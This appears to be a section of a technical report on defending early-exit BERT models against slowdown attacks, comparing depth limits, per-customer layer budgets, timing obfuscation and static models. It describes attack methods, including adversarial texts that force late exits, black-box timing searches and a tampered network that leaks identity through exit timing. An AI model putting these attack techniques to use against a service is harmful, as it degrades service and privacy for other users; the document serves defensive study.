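An operator can limit how much computation any text receives instead of trying to recognise attacks. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* recommends limiting the work that enters a compute-intensive stage rather than the results that leave it. For BERT, this means stopping at a chosen layer. A timeout that discards late answers while the layers keep running would save no computation.

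In an invented example, 1,000 honest texts leave a 12-layer model as follows:

| Exit layer | Texts | Exit layer with a limit of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 600 | 2 |
| 4 | 250 | 4 |
| 8 | 100 | 6 |
| 12 | 50 | 6 |

Without a limit, honest traffic uses an average of 3.6 layers. An attacker who forces 10% of the traffic to layer 12 raises the average to 4.4. With the limit, the average for honest traffic falls to 3.1, and the same attack raises it to 3.4. The limited service therefore uses less computation under attack than the unlimited service uses on honest traffic alone.

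The defence lowers accuracy for the 150 benign texts that would otherwise have continued past layer 6. Suppose the later exits classify 80% of them correctly and the exit at layer 6 classifies 70%. Accuracy then falls by 10 percentage points for this group, though by only 1.5 points over all the texts.

The texts that reach the limit would be those that the early exits can't classify confidently, such as mixed reviews or similarly worded questions with different meanings. Texts that slowed models in the attack papers often contained misspellings or broken grammar, so people writing in a second language might reach the limit more often than others, although none of those papers measured this. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* acknowledges that limits can make a system less useful and less fair.

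Unlike the other defences, a depth limit works even if the attacker knows about it. For BERT on SST-2 with a probability threshold of 0.9, Zhang and colleagues' attack raised the average number of layers used from 2.8 to 10.1, a factor of 3.6. With a limit of six layers, no attack could raise the average by more than a factor of about 2.1. An attacker who alters other people's texts could still lower accuracy by forcing the model to answer them from layer 6.

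An operator could apply the limit only when requests start to queue, so that hard texts get all twelve layers the rest of the time. An attacker who fills the queue would then lower the accuracy of other people's answers instead of delaying them.

### Budgets, prices and spare capacity

A service that limits the number of requests per customer could instead limit the number of layers it runs for each customer. If ordinary texts average 4 layers, an allowance of 1,000 texts an hour becomes 4,000 layers. An attacker whose texts all take 12 layers could then send only 333 an hour, and would use no more computation than a customer who sends 1,000 ordinary texts.

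A customer with unusually hard texts would also use up their budget sooner. The service could process that customer's remaining texts with a depth limit instead of refusing them. An attacker with ten accounts would have ten budgets, so the protection depends on how well the service controls accounts.

Charging customers for each layer they use makes attackers pay for the computation they cause, but if attackers alter texts that other customers submit, those customers pay instead. An itemised bill would also let an attacker see exactly which layer each text exited at, while monthly totals would reveal less.

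Extra servers protect the service without affecting accuracy. If ordinary texts average 4 layers, preparing for the worst case takes three times the capacity. Even covering an attack on a quarter of the traffic takes 50% more capacity, and with that total capacity the service could instead run a six-layer static model on every text.

### Hiding the response time

Black-box attackers such as those in the SlowBERT paper use response time to tell whether changing a text made it exit later. In *Weaponizing the Exit*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) used timing to identify which exit an input took in image networks with six exits. They were correct more than 99% of the time, both on a GPU and inside a protected part of a processor that hides data from the server's owner.

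In one attack on privacy, a cloud provider supplies a tampered network in which, for example, most photographs of white men leave at one exit. The provider can then guess who is in a customer's photograph from the response time alone.

Tian and colleagues tested two ways to hide which exit an image takes. In the first, an image that meets the exit rule exits with probability p and otherwise continues. If p is 0.5 and the later exits would also accept the image, it passes through one extra exit on average. For a BERT model that normally uses 4 layers, that would add 25% to the computation. The second method adds a random amount of useless computation after the exit, which they simulated as a random delay. With both methods, the privacy attack became less successful as the speedup shrank. They apparently did not test an attacker who adapts to either method.

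Random delays would probably protect less well against slowdown attacks than against a provider spying on customers, which sees each photograph only once. A slowdown attacker can send the same text repeatedly and average the times. On the GPU, the smallest gap between neighbouring exits was 0.26 milliseconds. With the largest delays in the simulation, averaging about 36 responses would reduce the random error to 0.1 milliseconds. The delays would therefore make the attacker's search require many more queries, but would not prevent it.

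A server could instead hold every answer until a full 12-layer run would have finished, and process other texts in the meantime. This hides the exit layer from users and keeps the saving in computation, but every user waits as long as for plain BERT. It also does not stop an attacker who knows the model's parameters or prepares the texts on a similar model.

### When a static model is the better choice

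An adaptive model saves computation only while enough of its traffic consists of easy, honest texts. If honest texts use a layers on average, attacked texts use d, and a static model always uses s, the two models need the same computation when the attacked share of the traffic is

f = (s − a) / (d − a)

Above that share, the static model is cheaper. This leaves out the small cost of the exit classifiers and the effects of batching.

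Chen and colleagues' results for BERT with the entropy rule give an idea of where this point lies. They set the rule to lose at most 2% of the model's performance. On SST-2, the average text used 5.0 layers normally and 10.9 under attack, so a six-layer model needs less computation once about 17% of the texts are attacks. On QQP, the share is about 30%. On the other six test sets, the early-exit model used more than six layers even without an attack.

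BERT-of-Theseus nearly matched BERT on SST-2 and QQP, which makes it a strong alternative for those tasks. It lost about 3 points on CoLA and RTE, where the early-exit model is more accurate but uses more computation. Adaptive models with better-trained exits than DeeBERT's could also tolerate a larger share of attacks.

The static model is therefore the safer choice when strangers write much of the input, when each answer has a strict deadline, or when the operator can't afford servers for the worst case. Early exits are more attractive when the operator trusts the people who write the input and most texts are easy. On DBpedia, for example, FastBERT saved 90% of BERT's computation, far more than halving the layers would.

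Some methods that look static do more computation on some inputs than on others. *Energy-Latency Attacks* describes dynamic quantisation, which stores most values inside a model at low precision but processes unusually large ones at higher precision. An attack called QuantAttack alters images to produce more of these large values, which increases the computation. BERT-of-Theseus does not have this weakness, because its precision is fixed.

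Adding exits to a six-layer compressed model should work better than stopping a 12-layer BERT at layer 6, because the compressed model's last layer is trained to produce final answers. If ordinary texts then used three layers on average, an attack could at most double the computation, and servers sized for six layers per text could handle it.
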